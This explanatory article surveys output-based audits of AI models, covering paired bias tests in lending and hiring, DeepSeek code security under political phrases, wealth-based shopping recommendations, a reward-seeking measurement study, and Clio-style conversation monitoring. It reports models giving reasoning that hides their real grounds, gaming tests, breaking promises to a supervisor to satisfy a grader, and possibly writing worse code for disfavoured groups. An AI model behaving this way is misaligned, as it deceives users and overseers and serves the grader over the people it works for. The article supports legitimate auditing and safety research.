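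A model missing from the table may still have the bias, because the pipeline leaves out biases that the model openly cites. The pipeline reported no admissions biases for Grok 4.1 Fast, but it had dropped 87% of the proposed details before testing because the model cited them in its reasoning on the original applications.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion than for those with a majority religion, over 2,500 applications. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In the pair the researchers print, both responses discuss the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treats it as an insurmountable concern and the other decides that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighs it. Someone who read either response alone would see an ordinary judgement about a borderline applicant.

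In one pair from the ethnicity test, the applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor, raised possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Both readings are defensible, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to suspect anything. Even this pair could be a random flip. The ethnicity effect was 6.0 points over 1,490 pairs, and its p-value implies that the decision flipped in roughly 150 of them, with about 120 favouring the minority applicant and 30 favouring the majority one.

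Arcuschin and colleagues don't claim that the models hide their reasons deliberately. They treat the reasoning as another output to check.

The pipeline was tested on biases planted in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. It caught 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly flagged none of the 40 that the model was told to state openly. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini misclassified the reasoning as citing the detail. But the secret instructions were to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, so the test is little evidence of how often the pipeline catches a 3-point effect.

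Repeating the search reveals more about small effects than running it once. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, a gender effect appeared every time, English proficiency and formal tone appeared four times, and minority ethnicity appeared twice. No two runs found effects in opposite directions. The researchers calculate that at typical sample sizes the pipeline reliably detects only effects of about 4 to 5 points or more, so it probably misses many smaller ones.

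The paper's confidence intervals make the evidence look weaker than it is. Of the 52 intervals, 17 include zero, although every effect had passed a stricter McNemar's test. The researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti-Caffo method, which is designed for two separate groups and ignores the pairing, so the intervals are too wide. The effect sizes may be somewhat too high, because a search that stops when a result looks strong tends to stop when chance has inflated the result.

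### Comparing free-text answers

McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no decision. Medical advice and essays are harder to compare because two answers to the same prompt will almost always differ in wording. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares whole sets of answers instead.

One method is to sample k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed prompt, convert them all to embeddings, and measure how similar the answers are. Similarities among the original answers show how much the model's answers vary without the change. Similarities between original and changed answers reflect that same variation plus any effect of the change. The effect size is the distance between these two distributions of similarities.

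To find out whether luck could explain the distance, they pool the 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate the distance again. They repeat this B times. If the change had no effect, the real split should look like any random one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random splits with at least the observed distance) / (1 + B)

The researchers tried this on a healthcare question, adding instructions to act in a certain role. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, shifted the answers significantly, but non-medical roles such as comedian and child did so in five of eight tests. For Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, three of the four medical roles shifted the answers and none of the non-medical roles did.

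A significant result means only that the answers changed, which could be a drop in quality or just a more cheerful tone. The result also applies to one prompt and depends on the embedding. If two answers recommend different doses in nearly the same words, their embeddings could be so close that the test misses the difference. Rauba and colleagues also found that changes were harder to detect in longer prompts.

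A grader can compare the quality of answers more directly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics in American politics and nine kinds of task. One prompt might ask the model to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy, and its partner might ask it to argue for a Republican one. The two answers should differ in content, so the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether they are equally helpful. It also records refusals and how much each answer acknowledges opposing views.

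Gemini 2.5 Pro gave even-handed answers to 97% of pairs, Grok 4 to 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 to 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 94%, GPT-5 to 89% and Llama 4 Maverick to 66%. Some models ran with their usual system prompts and others without, which Anthropic warns could affect the comparison.

These scores don't show which side a model favours. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader can choose the first answer, the second answer or "similarly helpful", and only the last option counts towards the score. A score of 95% leaves about 68 unequal pairs. A model that favoured the left in 34 of them and the right in 34 would be uneven in quality but have no political lean, while one that favoured one side in 60 and the other in 8 would have an obvious lean. Both would score 95%, but McNemar's test on the unequal pairs would distinguish them. Even a clear lean could have an innocent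 explanation, because one position on a topic may have better evidence.

The results also depend on the grader's standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of a subsample, while people in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer only said the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs as unequal.

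### Versions that differ in more than one way

A paired test misleads if the two versions differ in anything besides the detail under study, because it attributes every difference in outcome to that detail. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that the African-American names in their study might signal social class as well as race. They compared the names' callback rates with the education of mothers who gave their children those names, and found little relationship.

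Other details are harder to interpret because they signal several things at once. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, but Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus. Their best evidence that the models were responding to race required access to more than outputs: the gap shrank when they neutralised internal activity associated with race.

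Automatically written versions need particular care. The filter Arcuschin and colleagues used removed 42% of their hypotheses, but some of the pairs they print still differ in extra ways. In the test of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a nice vacation and the formal applicant wants one for a vacation with the whole family, so the model may have responded to the family as well as the tone. In the Spanish test, the new résumé adds translation work as well as Spanish.

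Reading a sample of pairs catches many such problems. As a control, investigators can also swap one White name for another, or reword a sentence without changing its meaning. If these changes also shift the decisions in one direction, something other than the suspected detail is affecting the model.

Results also depend on how the versions express the detail. The hiring search tested gender in six overlapping ways, such as changing pronouns, changing first names, or adding phrases like "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, four of the six were significant, with effects from 2.8 to 5.1 points in favour of women. For Gemma 3 27B, only one was significant, at 5.0 points. An investigator who had tried just one of the other five would have reported no unstated gender bias in Gemma. Because some tests overlap, the 52 effects in the paper represent fewer than 52 separate biases.

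### The order of the candidates

Some tests ask a model to choose between two people, and the order in which they appear may also affect the choice. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models make such choices. Being chosen meant a benefit in 12 scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and a harm in 12 others, such as a layoff or an eviction. The two people's documents differed, so Rozado presented each pair twice, swapping the gender labels the second time.

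In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. They chose the first person listed in 57.2%, so order mattered slightly more than gender. Swapping the labels put the woman first in half the decisions, which kept the order effect out of the gender result. It also makes it possible to separate the two cases. If w₁ is the share of women chosen when the woman came first, and w₂ the share when she came second, then

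(w₁ + w₂) / 2 = 0.564 and (w₁ + 1 − w₂) / 2 = 0.572

The solution is w₁ = 63.6% and w₂ = 49.2%. A test would have found a large preference for women if it always listed the woman first, and almost none if it always listed her second.

The safest approach is to run every comparison in both orders, because investigators can't correct for order by subtracting a standard effect. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models favour the first option when the options are good and later options when they are poor. The effect also varies between experiments. In an earlier hiring test with 22 models, Rozado found that the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

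In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, several models slightly preferred Candidate A when the researcher replaced names with the neutral labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". The preference for women became negligible when models rated one CV at a time. In the 2026 report, the preference for women disappeared in the unfavourable scenarios, where the models chose men 51.3% of the time. A result from one kind of decision may therefore not apply to another, even for the same model and the same two groups.

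### Bare and realistic prompts

Many bias tests use prompts with little more than a résumé and a question. Using prompts like these with an instruction not to discriminate, Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points in four open models. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture. The instruction stayed in place, but the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

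The effects of added context were hard to predict. When Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o could answer only yes or no, adding a description of Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The language about diversity in Meta's description did not seem to explain the gaps, which were similar after the researchers deleted it.

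Reading the reasoning didn't reveal the bias here either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's race or gender, and neither appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning.

Finding no bias with a bare prompt is therefore weak evidence about a deployed system. An investigator who can get the employer's actual prompt should use it. This may also make it harder for the model to detect that it is being tested for bias. Karvonen and Marks's prompts still simplified real hiring, since most lacked a detailed job description.

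### A causal effect may be fair

If the two versions differ in only one detail, a lopsided set of flips shows that the detail changes the model's decisions, but not that the change is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave users to judge whether it is a problem. Preferring fluent English might be reasonable when hiring a copywriter but hard to defend when approving a loan. Spanish could be a useful skill even in the IT job at Meta, which didn't require it.

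People also disagree about what fairness requires when the changed detail is race or gender. Rozado distinguishes individual fairness, which means treating people the same whatever their group, from group fairness, which can mean treating them differently to get more equal outcomes. A paired test that varies the applicant's group checks only for individual fairness, so someone who values group fairness might accept some of the gaps it finds.

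A lender's model could ignore names, pass every paired test on them, and still reject one group far more often because that group has lower credit scores on average. To find the disparity, the investigator has to compare outcomes across real applicants. Rozado recommends making this comparison even when the model sees no names or other demographic details.

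## Paired tests of code security, shopping advice and reward-seeking

Most paired tests vary the person a model is judging. Researchers can also vary the person the model is working for, to see whether some customers get less secure code or advice to buy more expensive products. They can also vary what the model believes its training rewards. In all these tests, showing that the model's behaviour differs between the two versions is much easier than explaining why.

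### Insecure code for Tibet

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether politically sensitive phrases unrelated to the coding tasks made the model's code less secure. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity software, so it profits when companies worry about insecure code.

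Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. They combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most versions continued with a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran the model's weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers. Another model graded each program's security from 1 to 5.

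With no added phrase, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. With "an industrial control system based in Tibet", 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. It also reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people of western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) led to significantly less secure code. But it doesn't publish the rate for each phrase, the p-values, the name of the test, or any correction for the number of phrases. It also leaves out the tasks, the grader's instructions and the score at which a program counted as vulnerable.

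The published numbers do allow a rough check. Each version of the prompt produced about 250 outputs, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68 programs. If the two sets of outputs were independent,

z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √( [0.272 × 0.728 + 0.190 × 0.810] / 250 ) ≈ 2.2

The p-value is about 0.03, which would be reasonable evidence from a single planned comparison. But the researchers could compare 120 phrases with the baseline. After a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons, a significant result needs a z-score of about 3.5, and this one falls short.

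Pairing the programs by task might raise the z-score above 3.5, since both sets came from the same 50 tasks. This would happen if differences between easy and hard tasks made up more than about 60% of the total variation, which is possible if the model nearly always gets some tasks right and others wrong. Even then, the result would establish the effect only for these 50 tasks.

Pooling outputs across customer descriptions could help even more. The published list contains 13 named organisations, 12 other descriptions of the customer and 9 political or geographical settings, counting "none" in the last two groups. Since 12 × 9 + 13 = 121, the researchers seem to have combined every setting with each of the 12 descriptions. That would give about 3,000 outputs that mention Tibet and 3,000 matching outputs with no setting. With samples that large, a gap of 4 points would probably be statistically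 significant even after a correction for eight settings. The claims of significance may rest on such a comparison, but readers can't tell.

The Tibet prompt also changes two things, since it adds both a place and an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, relaying earlier figures from the same research, gives a flaw rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. Compared with that rate, Tibet adds only 4.4 points, and the unpaired z-score falls to about 1.1. The same article gives 42.1% for a project run by the militant group Islamic State. That 19-point gap is much harder to attribute to luck, but this is also the case where the fewest people would object to bad code. One reader asked whether DeepSeek should be providing perfect code for Islamic State.

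The grader is another source of uncertainty. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 randomly chosen programs. If its mistakes were the same for every customer, they would make a real gap look smaller. Suppose it missed 9% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 9% of sound ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then turn 19% and 27.2% into about 12% and 22%. It would be more serious if the grader was stricter when a program's comments contained the word "Tibet". If its false alarm rate doubled to 18% for those programs, that alone would explain the whole gap. The sample of 85 can't rule this out because it contains fewer than one program per phrase on average. Removing the political words before grading would have been a simple safeguard, but CrowdStrike doesn't mention doing so.

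Refusals complicate the comparison further. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. It would plan the program in detail in its reasoning, then refuse in one line. These refusals are obvious without statistics, but they affect the flaw rate of the remaining programs. If a model refuses mostly easy tasks, its flaw rate rises even though no individual program has got worse. A fair comparison uses only tasks that the model completed under both prompts.

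### Attempts to repeat the result

The researcher gersonkroiz reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. The team tried several sets of tasks and grading instructions, and much heavier hints than the original ones, including a prompt that placed the model at a company that promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. None of this made the code reliably worse. The team warned that it had no security background and that the original publication left out details that may matter.

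This failure is weak evidence against the original finding, because in one of the main experiments the grader marked about 85% of programs as vulnerable even without a political phrase. A commenter at first suspected the grader was wrong, but read some of the programs and concluded that they really were insecure. The flaw rate therefore had little room to rise. In CrowdStrike's result, the odds of a flaw were about 1.6 times higher, and the same increase would raise an 85% rate only to 90%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 680 independent programs per condition.

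Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a larger follow-up with newer models, tests a different suspicion, that Chinese models write worse code for the US government. Its main comparison added the phrase "for a United States federal agency" to the same kind of system prompt. The vulnerability score rose 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model.

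The report gives no significance tests for these changes. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* says that only 1,016 of 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, because of refusals. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 phrases, each combination would have seven or eight scored programs. The contractor repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the combinations behind the main results may have more. But it counts DeepSeek among the "three of four" Chinese models that got worse, and DeepSeek's 5% change could easily be luck in such a noisy score. The direction of the change also doesn't match the older result, in which DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American clients, according to Tom's Hardware.

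The refusal tests have a better control. Booz Allen wrote pairs of requests from US agencies that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia, such as requests for tools to detect each country's hackers. A model that protects Chinese interests should refuse only the China version, whereas one that objects to helping US agencies should refuse both. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", but its own chart shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80% on such tasks. The claim therefore can't be literally true, although the models may still refuse requests about China more often than those about Russia.

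The company sells this kind of testing to the US government and recommends banning Chinese models from government work. Outside experts interviewed by Fox News disagreed about the findings. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the evidence did not support the causal claims and called the prompts unnatural. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was probably small in practice.

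Even a harmless description of the user can change a model's code. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models programming puzzles with 18 different descriptions of the developer they were helping, varying nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a prompt that had no description, the descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct programs by 1.5 percentage points on average. Every description raised GPT-OSS-120B's share, by 3.4 to 5.7 points.

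Comparing "Tibet" with no phrase therefore mixes the effect of mentioning Tibet with the effect of adding any description. A better control changes only the place name. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic link between the descriptions and security flaws, but this is weak evidence about DeepSeek because they tested other models, included no politically sensitive groups, and used programming puzzles, which rarely involve the passwords and databases where such flaws usually occur.

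### Several explanations for one difference

Better data could confirm that the Tibet phrase changes the code without showing why. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to decide, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has harmful side effects on unrelated behaviour. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which could affect its programming. Tom's Hardware lists other possibilities, including deliberate sabotage, a shortage of training material from places like Tibet, and extra effort to win American customers.

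Investigators can narrow down the explanations by adding prompts for which they predict different results. If the only problem is that the model has seen too little code from Tibet, its code for Greenland or Bhutan should be worse too. If it has learned to associate some groups with wrongdoing, its code for an Italian crime syndicate should also be worse. The high rate for Islamic State fits this second explanation well, but China bans that group too, so the result doesn't exclude a policy aimed at groups the government opposes.

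If the model wrote worse code only for the Chinese government's opponents, the first two explanations would look weak. That pattern still would not prove intent, since training a model to repeat official views might produce it by accident. Booz Allen likewise says it has no proof that the flaws its tests found were intentional, and Heim told Fox News that he thought deliberate triggers of this kind were implausible. To determine intent, investigators would need evidence beyond the model's outputs, such as DeepSeek's training data or internal documents.

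### Dearer recommendations for richer users

Giving richer users more expensive recommendations could be exploitation or good service. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal shopping agents that could look up facts about their users. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five features with two settings each: wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. For each request, the agent searched a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or computer science doctoral programmes and recommended five. The researchers recorded the average price of those five.

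Each rich user had a poor counterpart with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood, which gave 16 pairs. McNemar's test can't use price differences, so the researchers used an exact sign-flip test, which applies the same coin-toss logic to them. It calculates the average difference under all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of plus and minus signs, then finds the share of those averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. If the richer user got the more expensive recommendations in all 16 pairs, the p-value would be 2 / 65,536, or about 0.00003. The researchers then applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across models and products.

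Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the richer users for every kind of product with enough valid data. The table shows the gap between rich and poor users for some of the 13 models. The last column shows the gap when the researchers blocked the agent from looking up the user's wealth.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, wealth blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $4 |
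| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $17 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | −$11 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | −$1 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | −$2 |

The last column, with wealth blocked, is a check on the method. The agent could not look up anything that distinguished the rich group from the poor group, because the other four features were equally common in both. The remaining gaps, of up to $17, show how large a gap chance can produce, and GPT-5-nano's $13 gap is no larger than that. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's wealth in 87% of runs but made little use of it when recommending flights.

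That column doesn't show that hiding financial data would protect real users. Real executives tend to be richer than hourly workers, so an agent could guess wealth from a job title. Priyanshu and colleagues deliberately removed this link by inventing as many poor executives as rich ones. When they blocked job information instead of financial data, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171. They suggest that the model then gave more weight to the financial facts still available to it.

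Agents also worked out wealth from emails. Each user had an inbox of ten messages, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. A message about the annual tax filing might mention $847,000 in capital gains for a rich user and $31,400 in wages for a poor one. When agents could see only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248 after reading two emails, but only $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, probably because it opened both financial emails first in 97% of runs, so after two emails it had read nothing else.

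The price gap could be defended as personalisation. Someone with a large income may well prefer a direct flight in business class, and someone who is short of money may be glad not to see one. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a price gap alone doesn't show whether users are better or worse off, but they point out that the adjustment was lopsided. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, the agents raised insurance recommendations by $172 a month for rich users but lowered them by only $14 for poor ones. This looks more like upselling than balanced tailoring, but it could also happen because an agent with no information already recommends fairly cheap plans.

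Requests for the cheapest flight are a better test, because they rule out paying more for comfort. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, although the list started at $91. A preference for comfort can't justify that difference. The models also rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price.

The defence is much stronger for the other two models whose results the researchers break down by request. When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had the largest overall gap, $198, but that is an average over four kinds of request: any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, and one under $200. Most of that gap must come from requests that left room for judgement about what the user would like. The paper's conclusion that agents override users' preferences "in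 most cases" is therefore too strong for these results.

The price measure averages five recommendations, so an agent could put the cheapest flight first for everyone and still show a gap by adding more expensive alternatives for rich users. Counting how often the first recommendation was the cheapest flight would be a stricter test. A firm price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so users can set one to try to avoid the problem. The test also used invented users with extreme incomes, making single requests. The gaps could be smaller for people with more ordinary incomes.

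### Reward-seeking and opposed beliefs

Asking for the cheapest flight works as a test because a model that follows the user's instructions will choose differently from one that spends according to the user's wealth. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's motives. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks will get a high score.

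The question arises because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This grader is part of the model's training, unlike the graders that investigators use to label outputs. The researchers define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. It is hard to see in ordinary use because, if users want working code and the grader rewards working code, a reward-seeking model and a model that aims to help its users will write the same program.

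Giving the model a new belief about the grader isn't enough to show whether it is seeking reward. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts using them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments, when they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it started using list comprehensions.

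Their solution is to teach two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use list comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers them, users don't) − R(users prefer them, grader doesn't)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. A model that has only a general tendency to use list comprehensions uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero. In effect, the two copies are a counterfactual pair that differs in a belief.

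The researchers fine-tune each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treat the belief about these preferences as fact. They don't state the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such a statement as a test. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't just imitate what it reads.

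To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version served. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader's preference conflicted with users'. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, so the method did not always identify the known answer. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, though they found that it had moved towards users compared with the original model.

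They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. None had received safety training, and none was the model that OpenAI released. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When two of the other parties disagreed with each other, the gap changed comparatively little. If later versions had only become better at absorbing documents, that gap should have grown too. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the others.

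In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

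| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers usually report gaps in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because differences between percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, showed the same pattern.

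Before learning either belief, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Telling it that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore made little difference, while telling it that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. This fits a model that had already assumed finishing the task would be rewarded. It also means that a low rate of lying in a safety test could reflect what the model thinks the test rewards.

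As another check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Because another group had trained the models and the documents never mentioned the cheating methods, this is good evidence that the measure detects more than one memorised trick.

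Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed some of this behaviour. On separate tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the early and late o3 versions mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Inferring a motive from these gaps still depends on several assumptions. Fine-tuning creates a new model, but the conclusion is about the original, so the documents must have changed little besides the intended beliefs. The documents about one party may also be more believable than those about another, which could bias any single gap. But every stage of o3 learned from the same documents, so this bias is a poor explanation for the increase during training. A stronger objection is that reinforcement learning may have made facts about graders easier to remember. In one published transcript, the late version recalls that the grader prefers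 single quotation marks but never mentions that the leadership prefers double ones, so it may not have been choosing between the two parties. The researchers examined several explanations based on memory and longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the trend.

A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. The researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a zero gap on a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that training didn't instil the beliefs. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family.

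Even a large and reliable gap doesn't show why the grader affects the model's behaviour. The model might treat a high score as a goal in itself, or it might seek approval to avoid retraining that would change some other goal. Either motive would produce the same gap, but the two could lead to very different behaviour when no grader is present. The measurement uses only outputs, but the investigator must be able to fine-tune the model, which customers of a closed model usually can't do without the developer's help.

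## Clustering conversations to find patterns nobody specified

Clustering software groups conversations that resemble each other, and an analyst looks through the groups for anything odd. Unlike with a paired test, the analyst can start without suspecting a particular problem. The method needs a large collection of real conversations, so most of this work happens inside the companies that run the models.

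### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It has five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and records its attributes, which the researchers call facets. Some are simple, such as the language or the number of turns. Others are short written answers, of at most two sentences, to a question such as what task the user wants done.
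2. Software converts each written answer into an embedding, in this case a list of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A larger model names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, so that it can pick out what sets the cluster apart.
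5. The same model groups the clusters under broader headings, in several rounds. An analyst can then start from a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of clusters.

The results appear as a map, which the analyst can colour by any facet, such as the share of refusals. At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Analysts normally see only the clusters, not the conversations in them. The first model leaves private details out of its summaries, and software deletes any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The model that names the clusters also omits private details, and a final check removes any description that could still identify someone. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

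To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of harmful conversations with 18 topics, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material and partly to overlapping topics.

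Both tests were easier than real use because the researchers supplied the list of topics and Clio only had to sort its clusters under them. When Clio also generated the topics, the researchers judged the results by eye and found most of them sensible, though one heading mixed geopolitics with technical support.

### Abuse spread over many accounts

Anthropic's staff used Clio to find a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts using the same elaborate prompt structure. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. In all three cases, Anthropic removed the accounts after authorised staff reviewed the clusters. Several of these operations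 varied their text enough to evade a simple search for repeated phrases.

For safety work like this, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. It doesn't publish its values of k, because abusers could use them to estimate how much traffic they can send without forming their own cluster.

Clustering also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers, which flag harmful conversations individually. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and where they disagreed, either Claude's ratings or the classifiers' flags were probably wrong.

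The classifiers often flagged job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence. But the ratings came from a model, and in less obvious cases the classifiers may have been right.

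### Many harmless actions by one user

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a web page could come from a developer testing the page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking visits. The click is the same in both cases, so a classifier that checks one request at a time can't tell them apart.

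Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe Anthropic's solution in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries in a single prompt, usually all from one user, and write a report on what the user seems to be doing. The report assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions. If a human reviewer finds the report worrying, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others before Anthropic acts.

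People judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues don't publish error rates for the second stage, where the model infers a pattern. They call the reports highly reliable, but the reviewers read each report before looking at the evidence, and that order could have swayed them.

The model has a list of known harms to flag, along with instructions to flag anything else that is obviously harmful. The system caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. Apart from known testers' activity, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

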